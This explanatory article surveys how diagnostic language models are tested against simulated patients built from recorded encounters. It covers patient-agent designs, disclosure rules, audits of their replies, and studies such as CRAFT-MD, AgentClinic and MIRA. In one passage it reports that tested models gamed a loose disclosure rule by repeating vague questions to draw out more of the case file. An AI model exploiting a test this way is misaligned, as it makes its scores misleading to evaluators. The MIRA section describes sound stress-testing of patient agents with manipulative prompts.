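# Testing diagnostic language models on simulated patients built from recorded encounters

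## What a simulated-patient test is and why it uses recorded encounters

A simulated-patient test measures how well a language model can reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering medical tests. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and with suitable instructions the same model can play a doctor, a patient or an examiner. In the test, the model playing the doctor talks to other software instead of a real patient. The software answers from the file of a case with an established diagnosis. Many of these files come from recorded encounters, which are records of real visits such as chart entries, test results, notes, or an audio recording and its transcript.

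### Diagnosis as a series of choices

A doctor meeting a new patient starts with an age, a sex and a complaint that many illnesses may fit. Each finding then shifts the odds among them. The odds of an illness after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as common the finding is in people with the illness as in people without it. If one in five patients with a given complaint has the illness, the odds are 1 to 4, and a finding four times as common in people with the illness raises the odds to 1 to 1. Collecting findings takes time and money and sometimes causes pain, so the doctor cannot collect them all. Much of the skill lies in choosing what to look for next, given the answers so far, and in knowing when to stop.

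A written exam question doesn't test whether a candidate would ask for the right information. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes an item in MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, as a clinical scenario, a question, four answer options and a reference answer. The scenario already contains the history and test results that matter, because its author knew the answer and chose them. A candidate who would never have asked about a recent trip abroad is told about it anyway. Shreya Johri, who co-led one of the early conversational tests, told Harvard Medical School that the wording often includes medical terms or buzzwords that simplify the diagnosis further.

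Language models mastered this format quickly. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that model scores on the US licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, against a human passing score of 60%. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard suite of such questions as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models all do so well that it hardly separates them.

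### Why the patient is simulated

Having an unvalidated model take histories from real patients would test its ability directly, but its mistakes could harm them. It may miss a heart attack or send a healthy person for a needless scan, and nobody knows beforehand how often. A simulation can at least estimate the error rate first, without putting patients at risk.

A simulated patient can also restart from the same state any number of times, so ten models can each conduct a first interview, which a real patient can give only once. Simulation saves time too. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. They estimated that people would need about 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to assess the results.

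Medical schools faced a similar problem with students and solved it with actors. A standardized patient is a person trained to portray a scripted case consistently for teaching or examination, so that every candidate sees the same illness. The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, is a set of timed encounters with standardized patients, scored on fixed criteria. The actor reveals most of the facts only when the candidate asks about them, and examiners can give marks for the questions as well as for the conclusion.

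Software patients are based on this design. Johri and colleagues compare their test to an OSCE, and AgentClinic uses an OSCE template for its clinical information. Teachers can also use software patients. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* describes virtual patients for communication training, built from five clinical case reports. Studies with human actors are still used as a later step toward clinical use.

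### What the records contain

Simulated patients can be written from scratch or built from records. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases by starting from a target disease and selecting findings that go with it. This method gives the author control over every detail, but because the findings are chosen to fit the diagnosis, the patients may resemble textbook descriptions more than real patients. In a recorded encounter, the findings came before the diagnosis and occurred together in one person. However, the record contains only what somebody chose to ask about, order and write down.

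How much a test can take from a record depends on who wrote it and when. A nurse writes a triage note in a minute or two when the patient arrives. It covers little beyond the complaint and basic measurements such as pulse and temperature, but the nurse writes it before knowing the diagnosis. Laboratory results are timestamped numbers, so they are easy to replay. A discharge summary gathers the whole stay into one narrative, and its author writes it at the end, knowing the outcome. Published case reports are even more polished, and doctors tend to publish the unusual cases. *DiagTrace* (2026) turned 510 case reports into an interactive test and extracted 5,911 separate events, an average of 11.59 per case, with imaging and history among the most common. Only a transcript preserves the patient's own words, including answers that didn't help with the diagnosis.

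Many tests that use hospital records rely on a single source, MIMIC-IV. The Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it from routine care (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Version 2.2 covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 adult patients between 2008 and 2019. Version 3.0 extends to 2022 and holds 546,028 admissions, according to *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, a study that used it. The tables include laboratory values, orders, prescriptions and diagnosis codes, and the free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports. Another module covers the emergency department (*Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*).

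Several features of MIMIC-IV matter for replaying a visit. To protect patients, its makers shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between events. Bacterial cultures appear only with their final interpretation, although the doctors at the time usually saw interim results too. The diagnosis codes come from billing staff, who may list up to 39 for one stay, and Johnson and colleagues warn against reading their order as a ranking of importance. These codes do not always supply a reference diagnosis, the one a test counts as correct. The notes also contain no conversation, so anyone who builds a talking patient from them must reconstruct the patient's speech from a doctor's summary of it.

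Access is free, but researchers must first complete training and sign a data use agreement. Warner and colleagues therefore used only fully open datasets, so that others could reproduce their results.

### The parts of a test and two ways to replay a record

Most tests of this kind have four parts. The tested model plays the clinician. A patient agent, usually another language model told to keep to the facts of one case, answers the tested model's questions. A source of results, which may be a simple lookup or another language model, returns examination findings, laboratory values and scans. Finally, a judge model compares the diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, which requires some understanding of language because "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" are the same disease. A program that answers with what a patient, clinician or laboratory is recorded as having said, done or found is called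 a replay agent, and the patient agent is the one that speaks as the patient.

In closed-loop replay, the tested model chooses the questions and tests, and the environment answers each choice from the record. In open-loop replay, the record plays forward in its original order, and the tested model comments on each new entry but cannot change what happens next. An open-loop test never needs an answer that the record lacks. But because the treating clinicians already chose the questions and tests, it shows how a model interprets evidence and reveals much less about how the model would have gathered it. A closed-loop test does examine how the model gathers evidence, but it has to handle off-record requests, which are questions or test orders whose answers the recorded encounter does not contain.

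### An invented case

The following case is fictitious. It stands for the sort of file that a test builder might extract from an emergency department record.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Opening line | Man, 61, with upper abdominal pain |
| History, nine facts | (1) pain below the right ribs for 14 hours; (2) it began two hours after a fatty meal; (3) it spreads to the right shoulder blade; (4) he has vomited twice; (5) he felt shivery overnight; (6) he had two shorter attacks in the past three months; (7) he takes amlodipine for high blood pressure; (8) he has never had abdominal surgery; (9) he drinks two glasses of wine a week |
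| Examination | Temperature 38.1 °C, pulse 98; tender below the right ribs, and he catches his breath when the doctor presses there |
| Four blood panels | Blood count: white cells raised at 14.2 × 10⁹ per litre; kidney function and salts: normal; liver panel: one enzyme slightly raised, bilirubin normal; pancreatic enzymes: normal |
| Ultrasound | Gallstones, a thickened gallbladder wall (5 mm), fluid around the gallbladder |
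| CT scan | None in the record |
| Final diagnosis | Acute cholecystitis |

Acute cholecystitis is inflammation of the gallbladder, usually caused by a stone blocking its outlet. Suppose a closed-loop test allows six turns, each made up of one move by the tested model and one reply.

After receiving the opening line, the model asks where the pain is and when it started. The patient agent gives only fact 1, in everyday words, though the file holds eight more. On the second turn, the model asks what might have brought the pain on and whether he has noticed anything else, and the patient agent mentions the meal, the vomiting and the shivering. The model's third question is whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs. This is a sensible question for a man of 61, since heart trouble can feel like stomach pain. But nobody wrote down an answer during the visit, so the patient agent replies that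 he is not sure.

On the fourth turn, the model requests his temperature and an abdominal examination, and the source of results returns the fever and the tenderness. On the fifth, it orders a CT scan, but the recorded encounter doesn't include one. In this version of the test, the reply is that no result is available; other designs generate a plausible one. The order uses up a turn either way. On the sixth turn, the model orders an ultrasound, which shows the gallstones and the thickened gallbladder wall. It then gives the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis, and the judge model marks it correct.

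The model gets full marks for diagnosis, having obtained four of the nine history facts and none of the four blood panels. It never received the normal pancreatic enzyme results, which are evidence against pancreatitis, a serious alternative explanation for the same pain. Whether to deduct marks for this omission is a scoring decision. In an open-loop replay of the same file, the model would have received the blood results without requesting them. If it had then requested a CT scan, the next entry would still have been the ultrasound.

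### From exam questions to conversation

Two tests did much to establish the closed-loop design, and both took most of their material from the exam questions they were designed to improve on. Johri and colleagues submitted CRAFT-MD (Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine) in August 2023 and published it in January 2025. It uses 2,000 short written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. A patient agent is given the case and answers in lay language, the tested model asks questions until it is confident in a diagnosis, and a judge model decides whether that diagnosis is equivalent to the correct one. The tested model also receives each case in its original written form, with and without the four answer options.

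Accuracy fell both when conversation replaced the vignette and when the answer options were removed. The last row of the table comes from the leaderboard that the Rajpurkar Lab, the Harvard group that developed the test, kept for later models.

| Model | Vignette, four options | Conversation, four options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
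| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| o1-preview | 93.1% | 74.5% | 51.0% | 36.5% |

Conversation could make a model's diagnoses less accurate because the model fails to obtain the facts or because it loses track of them across many short replies. To separate these causes, Johri and colleagues condensed each finished conversation into a single paragraph, containing only what the patient agent had disclosed, and asked for the diagnosis again. With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering about 4 of the 19 points it had lost. Most of the remaining loss probably reflects facts that the patient agent never disclosed. Dermatologists who read a sample of the skin cases judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, and GPT-3.5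 in 31%.

Some of the drop in accuracy came from the test itself, though. Without the answer options, a number of the vignettes fitted more than one disease, so even a skilled model could not have settled on one. The patient agent also sometimes denied symptoms that its vignette did not mention, which could mislead a model that had asked a good question. Ambiguous vignettes cannot explain why models did worse in conversation even when they were given the four options. The unfounded denials may explain part of that gap, since they occur only in conversation, and Johri and colleagues accept that such unreliable answers could make the models look less accurate than they are. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, by a different group, reports the same drop with neurosurgery board questions.

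AgentClinic, which Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) first posted as a preprint, uses a separate "measurement agent" to supply examination and laboratory findings. The tested model must order each one and has a total of 20 turns for questions and tests. The researchers built cases from exam questions and also from recorded encounters in MIMIC-IV. GPT-4 sorted each case into a structured file, which the researchers then checked by hand.

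On the 215 cases from MedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1%, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-3.5 36.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 scored lower on the hospital cases, at 42.9% and 34.0%. A model's score on the written MedQA questions only weakly predicted its score in the simulated clinic. Three physicians who worked under the same rules averaged 54%, but the margin of 28.5 points either way is too wide to rank them above or below any of the better models.

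Schmidgall and colleagues also measured how much of the relevant information GPT-4 extracted. The average was 67%, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. They call this a key factor in accuracy, but the difference is only nine points, so errors of reasoning may also account for some of the wrong diagnoses. The turn limit mattered more. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% with 20 turns to 25% with 10, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis, and it was 43% with 30 turns. Accuracy figures from such a test are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the turn limit.

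Newer models have outscored all of these. On the 333 simulated patients of KlinikeBench, Fang and colleagues measured 66.4% for GPT-4o and 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. On AgentClinic itself, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, report 75.4% for the general-purpose model Kimi-K2.6 and 79.6% for the medical model they trained from it. Because they replaced free dialogue with structured commands and used a different mix of cases, these figures are not exactly comparable with the old ones. The main failure they saw in the simulated clinic was the familiar one of diagnosing before the workup was complete.

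Conversation no longer lowers every model's score, either. Fang and colleagues compared a full interview with a one-shot diagnosis from an intake summary. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in the interview, while DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped from 63.9% to 29.4%. This comparison favors conversation more than the one in CRAFT-MD, because the interview gives access to tests as well as the history and medications covered in the summary. The best models still struggle to be thorough. Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of cases, but it also asked every required question and took every required action in only 29.4%. The model in the invented case, which diagnosed cholecystitis without ordering any blood tests, would probably have failed by that standard too.

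## How a patient agent answers from a record

A test can credit a model for a good question only if the patient agent answers it properly. If the agent mentions a fever before being asked, the model learns of it without having to ask. If the agent gets a fact wrong, a capable model may pursue the wrong disease. The simplest design puts the whole case file into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to play the patient. The agent in CRAFT-MD, which made unfounded denials, worked roughly this way. Later designs split the job into steps, so they rely less on one model following one long instruction.

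### One turn, step by step

Suppose the tested model asks the man in the invented case, "Do you have any long-term health problems, and have you ever had an operation?" *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a patient agent can classify the question, find the answer and word a reply. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the reply before the tested model sees it.

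A language model called the "state tracker" does the sorting, in up to three steps. It first decides whether the tested model is asking for information, giving advice, demanding a physical action, going off topic or ending the consultation. Here the tested model is asking for information. The tracker then decides whether the question is specific or vague. Questions about past illnesses and surgery always count as specific. Finally, it searches the patient's file and copies any text that answers the question. Here it would find fact 7, that he takes amlodipine for high blood pressure, and fact 8, that he has never had abdominal surgery.

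A second language model writes the reply. Its prompt contains the two copied facts, the rule for answering this type of question and the conversation so far. The other seven facts appear in the prompt only if they have already come up in the conversation, so the model can't reveal them by accident. It might write, "I take a tablet for my blood pressure. I've never had surgery on my stomach." Most designs instruct the model to use everyday wording like this. *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage* (Rashidian, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the patient agent to say "runny nose" instead of "sinus drainage".

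Now suppose the draft had been, "No, I'm healthy, and I've never had an operation." Errors like this occur. *MedEasy* (2026), which describes software for practising consultations, reports that the patient in an early prototype denied having high blood pressure, although the structured history listed it along with previous surgery. To catch such errors, Gong and colleagues break each case into atomic statements, each containing one fact, such as a symptom or its duration. When a draft conflicts with a statement, the system withholds the draft and adds a warning with the correct fact to the agent's prompt. The warning stays for the rest of the conversation so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

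The warning would fix the claim about the man's health, but probably not the claim that he has "never had an operation." The file rules out only abdominal surgery, and he may well have had his tonsils out. The claim adds to the file without contradicting it.

Gong and colleagues measured what each part of their design contributed. The agent's hallucination rate was 0.129 with an ordinary prompt, 0.076 when it had to keep to the atomic statements, and 0.049 when the correction loop was added. About two thirds of the improvement came from the way they stored the facts. Their 5,200 synthetic cases were generated from descriptions of diseases, and notes from real visits would be harder to divide into clean statements.

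### Rules for each kind of question

Liao and colleagues distinguish ten kinds of move the tested model can make and specify how the patient agent replies to each. The examples below apply their scheme to the invented case.

| Move by the tested model | Example | Required reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Hello, how can I help?" | The main complaint |
| Specific question, answer on file | "Does the pain spread anywhere?" | The matching fact |
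| Specific question, no answer on file | "Does it come on when you climb stairs?" | A denial or an expression of uncertainty |
| Vague question | "Where does it feel strange?" | A request to be more specific |
| Specific advice, result on file | "You should have an ultrasound." | The result |
| Specific advice, no result on file | "You should have a CT scan." | Agreement to follow the advice |
| Vague advice | "You should get some tests." | A request to be more specific |
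| Demand for a physical action | "Press below your ribs." | A reminder that this is an online consultation |
| Unrelated topic | "Have you seen any good films?" | A return to the consultation |
| Conclusion | "You have acute cholecystitis." | None |

In this scheme the patient agent also hands over test results, a job that AgentClinic gives to a separate measurement agent.

To check the simulator, Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rounds of dialogue for each of 50 real hospital cases, with questions of the different types. Human reviewers corrected the answers and labels, which produced 4,000 test questions. The simulator's replies resembled those of human role-players more closely than plain GPT-4's did, but its tracker sorted the questions slightly less accurately than people did.

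However, one of their measures is too lenient. It counts a reply about missing information as honest if the reply contains a word from a list of negative expressions. In their published example, the tested model asks whether a growth on the ear has become larger or harder. They labelled the answer as missing from the file, yet the patient agent says that neither the size nor the hardness has changed. A denial like this counts as honest even though it gives the tested model information that nobody recorded.

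In *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote synthetic cases with an opening presentation and a separate field of additional answers. The patient agent may disclose only what these contain. It can rephrase an answer but cannot add a symptom, a medicine or a test result, so it is easy to decide whether a reply was allowed. But someone has to prepare the permitted answers for every case, and with a recorded encounter that means extracting them from notes written for another purpose. The scoring software also has a list of the questions that a good history should include, which is hidden from the tested model. Kozlova and colleagues didn't preserve the exact prompts for their simulator, so nobody can reproduce its behavior precisely.

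### Changing the manner and keeping the facts

An agent that answers every question calmly and completely is unusually easy to interview. In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore store the patient's facts and manner separately. They built 170 patient profiles of 24 items each from MIMIC-IV and its emergency department module. Each patient had one of five conditions that a doctor can reasonably suspect from conversation alone: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, blocked bowel or stroke.

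Each profile can take on any of 37 personas. Six personalities, such as impatient, distrustful or verbose, combine with three levels of English and two levels of memory for medical history to make 36. The 37th is a highly confused patient, whose other traits stay fixed so that the confusion doesn't mix with, for example, poor English. Four clinicians talked to 108 of these simulated patients for 10 to 15 minutes each and rated their quality 3.89 out of 4 on average. In separate automatic ratings, most of the language models that Kyung and colleagues tried had trouble portraying impatience and distrust, perhaps because their safety training discourages hostile replies.

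A patient agent's persona can affect which facts it gives. A forgetful version of the man in the invented case might not remember what his tablets are for, so the tested model would have less information even though the file is the same. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to use the same personas as well as the same cases.

An agent playing a persona also improvises, so it has to keep track of the facts it makes up. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes an agent that records what the patient has revealed, including details missing from the original profile, and which questions the patient refused or avoided. If the man mentions early on that he had his tonsils out as a child, he can't deny it ten minutes later. The agent also tracks the patient's mood and attitude to the clinician, and updates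 both each time the clinician speaks.

### What the patient volunteers

A patient agent needs a disclosure rule that sets what it volunteers and what it reveals only when asked directly. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews, describes unprompted oversharing as a documented problem with simulated patients. Its design goals also exclude anything only a clinician would know. The man in the invented case can say it hurts below his ribs but shouldn't mention that his gallbladder wall is 5 mm thick.

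Rashidian and colleagues published the full rule for how their patient agent answers. The agent opens with a brief statement of the main problem and then gives one or two symptoms at a time. It mentions severity, duration and the absence of a symptom only when the tested model asks about them specifically. It withholds laboratory results and examination findings that a patient wouldn't reasonably know.

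The choice of rule can change how the invented interview goes. The model's second question, about what brought the pain on and "anything else" the man had noticed, drew out the meal, the vomiting and the shivering. Under Rashidian and colleagues' rule, he would probably have offered one or two of these. Under Liao and colleagues' rule, "anything else" is too vague, so he would have named the meal and asked what the doctor meant. He would not have mentioned the vomiting or shivering until the model asked about sickness or fever. With no rule at all, he might have recited all nine history facts at once, which would have made the interview little better than a written exam question.

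Liao and colleagues introduced the strict rule because they saw tested models exploit a looser one. By repeating vague questions, a model could draw out more and more of the file without having to identify the information it needed. To measure the problem, they calculate a reply's overlap with the whole file and subtract its overlap with the part that answers the question. The remainder is what the agent revealed without being asked. Doctors learn to begin with open questions, and real patients usually answer them, but under the strict rule a model that begins this way loses a turn.

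The opening statement can reveal too much as well. Kozlova and colleagues compared their system, Doctorina, with GPT-5 given a single instruction to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis. GPT-5 averaged 0.66 exchanges with the patient, so it often diagnosed from the opening statement alone. It still got 86.61% of the 254 cases right, against 91.34% for Doctorina, which averaged 11.85 exchanges. The scoring was lenient, because one correct diagnosis among several was enough. Even so, the opening statement apparently contained enough to name the disease in most cases, so careful disclosure afterwards could make little difference to the score.

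*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) limits what the patient reveals in another way. Won, Kook and Jo found that patients in PatientSim often described their symptoms in enough detail to settle the diagnosis, whereas real patients tend to begin with something like "my belly feels weird". Their version of the patient is vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. Three physicians compared the last reply in 41 conversations without knowing which version had produced it. They preferred the vague version in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. The physicians often disagreed, so this is modest evidence that vagueness makes the patient more realistic.

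Two physicians who read ten complete conversations noticed other faults. Some patients suddenly mentioned an important symptom late in the interview. Others suggested their own diagnosis, with remarks such as "it seems related to my previous clot problem". Such a remark can be faithful to the file and still give the tested model a clue it didn't get through its own questions.

### Audits of the replies

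Several groups have checked their patient agents' replies against the case files. The resulting error rates are low, but they refer to different units.

| Audit | Material | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won and colleagues | 265 turns in 45 conversations | Three annotators | 0.75% of turns contradicted the profile |
| Rashidian and colleagues | 519 conversations | Two clinicians | Both found the patient consistent in 97.7% of conversations |
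| Kyung and colleagues | Conversations based on 52 profiles | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% of sentences about profile items contradicted them |

Won and colleagues took their profiles from MIMIC-IV, with a labelled field for each kind of information, so the agent only had to look up the right one. The annotators agreed almost perfectly. However, the 0.75% error rate is based on only two errors in 265 turns, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.1% and 2.7%.

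A small error rate per turn also adds up over an interview. If each turn has a probability *p* of containing a contradiction, and errors occur independently, the probability of at least one in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.75%, that probability is 4.4% for six turns, about the average length in this audit, and 14% for twenty. The 2.3% of conversations that failed the review by Rashidian and colleagues may therefore reflect a lower error rate per turn than the 0.75% that Won and colleagues found.

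Rashidian and colleagues used first visits from a commercial data provider's health records, covering nine groups of symptoms. Two reviewers, both specialists in internal medicine or a related field, each read the case summaries alongside the conversations. Their questionnaire asked whether the simulated patient's answers were consistent, contradicted each other, or contradicted the summary. It had no option for invented details. The agent was also told to treat any symptom missing from the summary as absent. If it denied a symptom that the real patient had but nobody wrote down, the reviewers could not have noticed.

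Patient agents invent details much more often than they contradict the profile. Kyung and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the conversations sentence by sentence. It set aside greetings and expressions of feeling, matched each remaining sentence to items in the profile, and judged whether they agreed. With Llama 3.3 70B, the model they chose for the patient, about 39% of the informative sentences contained details missing from the profile. The smallest models contradicted the profile more often than larger ones did, in up to 6.1% of the relevant sentences.

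Kyung and colleagues deliberately allow such additions, because constant refusals to answer would cut the interview short. Clinicians rated the plausibility of the additions at 3.91 out of 4. But a plausible addition can still mislead. Pain when climbing stairs is plausible in a man of 61, and if the patient agent in the invented case had reported it, the tested model would have had good reason to suspect a heart problem.

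All three audits compared the replies with a prepared profile or summary of the visit. If whoever or whatever prepared it had turned "never had abdominal surgery" into "previous abdominal surgery", an agent repeating the mistake would have passed. The results also depend on the interviewer. In the PatientSim audit, GPT-4o mini asked the questions from a prompt that covered the standard topics, and a model with a less conventional approach might provoke more errors.

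An agent can also get the facts right and still not sound like a person. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 21 practice consultations in which people played patients with breathing problems. They gave the clinicians' 1,095 questions to ten language models and compared the models' answers with the human players'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human players in meaning. The human players averaged 12.9 words per turn, while the models ranged from 11.8 for GPT-4o to 89.7 for Mixtral-8x7B. Every model kept closer to the wording of the question than the human players did and used fewer fillers and hesitations. A 90-word reply also has room to disclose many more facts than a 13-word one. Real patients may talk differently from people playing them.

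### What a recording leaves out

A patient agent could be built from an audio recording, which preserves the patient's own words. In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) tested how much a transcript reveals. They used 134 hours of conversation from 439 real visits to three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. For 245 of the visits, they also had questionnaires, usually completed shortly before the appointment, in which patients rated their problems with voice, cough or swallowing from 0 to 4.

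GPT-5 recovered the course of a visit much more easily than the patient's condition. It divided each transcript into phases such as history, physical examination and plan, and a reviewer judged 94.8% of the 212 phases checked to be correct. When GPT-5 tried to complete the questionnaires from the transcripts, it found no evidence for 63% of the 2,730 items. On the rest, its scores agreed only moderately with the patients' own (weighted kappa 0.508, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Its scores were off by about one point on average and tended to underestimate how bad the symptoms were.

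GPT-5 misreading the transcripts probably explains little of the missing information. One of the researchers checked 120 items by hand and found that the transcript justified every score and every decision to leave an item blank. Errors in the automatic transcription may have hidden some answers, and a transcript doesn't capture tone of voice or gestures. Some patients may also have seen no need to repeat aloud what they had just written down.

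The gaps follow a rough pattern. Patients often talked about practical difficulties, such as making themselves heard or the effort of swallowing solid food, but were less likely to mention embarrassment, feeling left out of conversations or no longer enjoying meals. Chen and colleagues studied only a few kinds of clinic, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. A patient agent built from one of these transcripts would have the same gaps. If a tested model asked a man with swallowing trouble whether he still enjoyed eating, that might be a better question than his own doctor asked, but the agent would often have no recorded answer.

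## Replaying the clinicians' decisions and the chart

A patient agent can supply only what a patient would know. The rest of the invented case, from the fever to the thickened gallbladder wall, is in the chart because a nurse or doctor chose to look for it. Test builders use these recorded choices in three ways. They replay them in order and have the model give a diagnosis at each stage, they return the recorded results when the model orders a test, or they compare the model's orders with the treating doctors' orders.

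### Playing the record forward

A team from Harvard Medical School and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used open-loop replay in the emergency-department part of a study that *Science* published on 30 April 2026. The researchers cut off the records of 76 emergency patients at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and two experienced hospital physicians each gave diagnoses from the text available so far. Two other physicians scored all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

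At triage, with little more than a complaint and a few basic measurements to work with, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from about nine of the 76 patients to about two, and a lead of two patients could easily be due to chance.

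As in any open-loop replay, the team did not have to invent any answers, and the same method would work in any hospital that timestamps its notes. But o1's rise from 67% to 82% came from evidence that nurses and doctors had gathered between the cuts, so the study cannot show what o1 would have asked or ordered. The physicians in the comparison also read notes and could not question anyone.

### Supplying results on request

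In a closed-loop test, the model has to request the information it needs. An early large example was MIMIC-CDM, which Hager and colleagues described in 2024 in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*. They took 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV with one of four abdominal conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The model received the written history, then requested examination findings, laboratory values and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis. The open models tested, all based on Llama 2, diagnosed less accurately than physicians and often ignored treatment guidelines. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still used. Its main gap was that it didn't test how well a model interviews a patient, because a doctor had already taken the complete history.

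*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) added the interview and a much wider choice of actions. Its system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and works inside a sandboxed record system, a copy of hospital software cut off from any live patient. The record system uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, so the model has to place orders in the form that real hospital software would accept.

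Suppose MIRA suspects pneumonia. It fills in an imaging request with the scan type (CT), body region (chest) and a short note for the radiologist. The system files the request, looks for a matching report in the patient's MIMIC-IV record and returns the text. Blood tests work the same way, except that MIRA must list every value it wants. In a published example from Ferber and colleagues, the system returned values for potassium and white cells but "N/A" for albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer, which were not in the record. When a test had been repeated during the stay, the system returned only the earliest result, so that the patient would appear as on arrival.

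| Tool | What MIRA can request |
|---|---|
| Physical examination | The recorded findings |
| Blood tests | Any of 246 separate values |
| Urine tests | Any of 28 values |
| Microbiology | Any of 176 tests |
| Imaging | 16 types of study and 19 body regions |
| Procedures | A search through 85,257 names, with up to ten matches each time |
| Medication | Drug, dose, timing and one of 33 routes |
| Patient history | Earlier documents, for pancreatic cancer cases only |
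| Plan | A list of next steps, written by a language model |
| Admission | A working diagnosis, which closes the case |

Many of the patients with pancreatic cancer came to the hospital with outside reports, for example of a CT scan that had already found a mass. MIMIC-IV mentions these reports in the discharge summaries but has no separate entries for them, so Ferber and colleagues summarized the reports and let MIRA look them up with the history tool. This is realistic for a referral, but it makes those cases a weaker test of diagnosis than the others.

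#### The patient agent

The patient agent receives a summary of the history and a list of the medicines the patient took before admission. Its prompt instructs it to answer closed questions narrowly, answer open ones in one to three sentences, and treat any symptom missing from the summary as absent. The summary can include events from after the patient's arrival, which the prompt instructs the agent not to reveal.

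A referee asked for proof that the agent was reliable, so the researchers reworded 622 questions from real conversations and put them to the agent again. A physician judged the two answers consistent in 99.4% of pairs. Of the original answers that could be checked against the history, 99.3% agreed with it. But the rules counted an answer as agreeing if it denied a symptom the history didn't mention, so this audit, like the one by Rashidian and colleagues, couldn't show whether such denials were true of the real patient.

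The researchers also checked whether the agents gave away the diagnosis. In 933 conversations, they found no agent that revealed it early, although in 31 the agent mentioned earlier tests that the patient would have known about. They then tried 11 manipulative prompts on each of 80 cases. In one prompt, a supposed head of department demanded all possible diagnoses. None of the 880 replies revealed the diagnosis.

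#### Accuracy and the comparison with physicians

The full set has 574 cases: 148 of appendicitis, 129 of cholecystitis, 90 of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 54 of diverticulitis, 52 of pancreatitis, 49 of urinary tract infection, 29 of pneumonia and 23 of pancreatic cancer. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of them correctly. Nearly half of the cases were appendicitis or cholecystitis, so this figure depends heavily on those two conditions. A judge model graded each diagnosis as correct or incorrect, and its grades agreed with a physician's on 96.5% of a checked sample. A diagnosis only had to match at the level of the condition, so an answer of bile duct stones "with possible cholecystitis" counted as cholecystitis.

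Physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation, typing questions to the same patient agent and ordering tests through a graphical interface. One group had four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and two specialists. A second group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. Within each group, only one physician saw any given case.

Because MIRA and the physicians saw the same patients, the informative cases are those in which only one of them was right. Against the board-certified group, MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the physician alone in 18. That 30-case difference is 9.6 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.0003). Against the mixed group, MIRA alone was right in 64 cases and the physician alone in 14, a difference of 16.1 points. After Ferber and colleagues corrected for eight comparisons,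 MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians was not statistically significant for any single condition, so there is little evidence about which illnesses it handles better.

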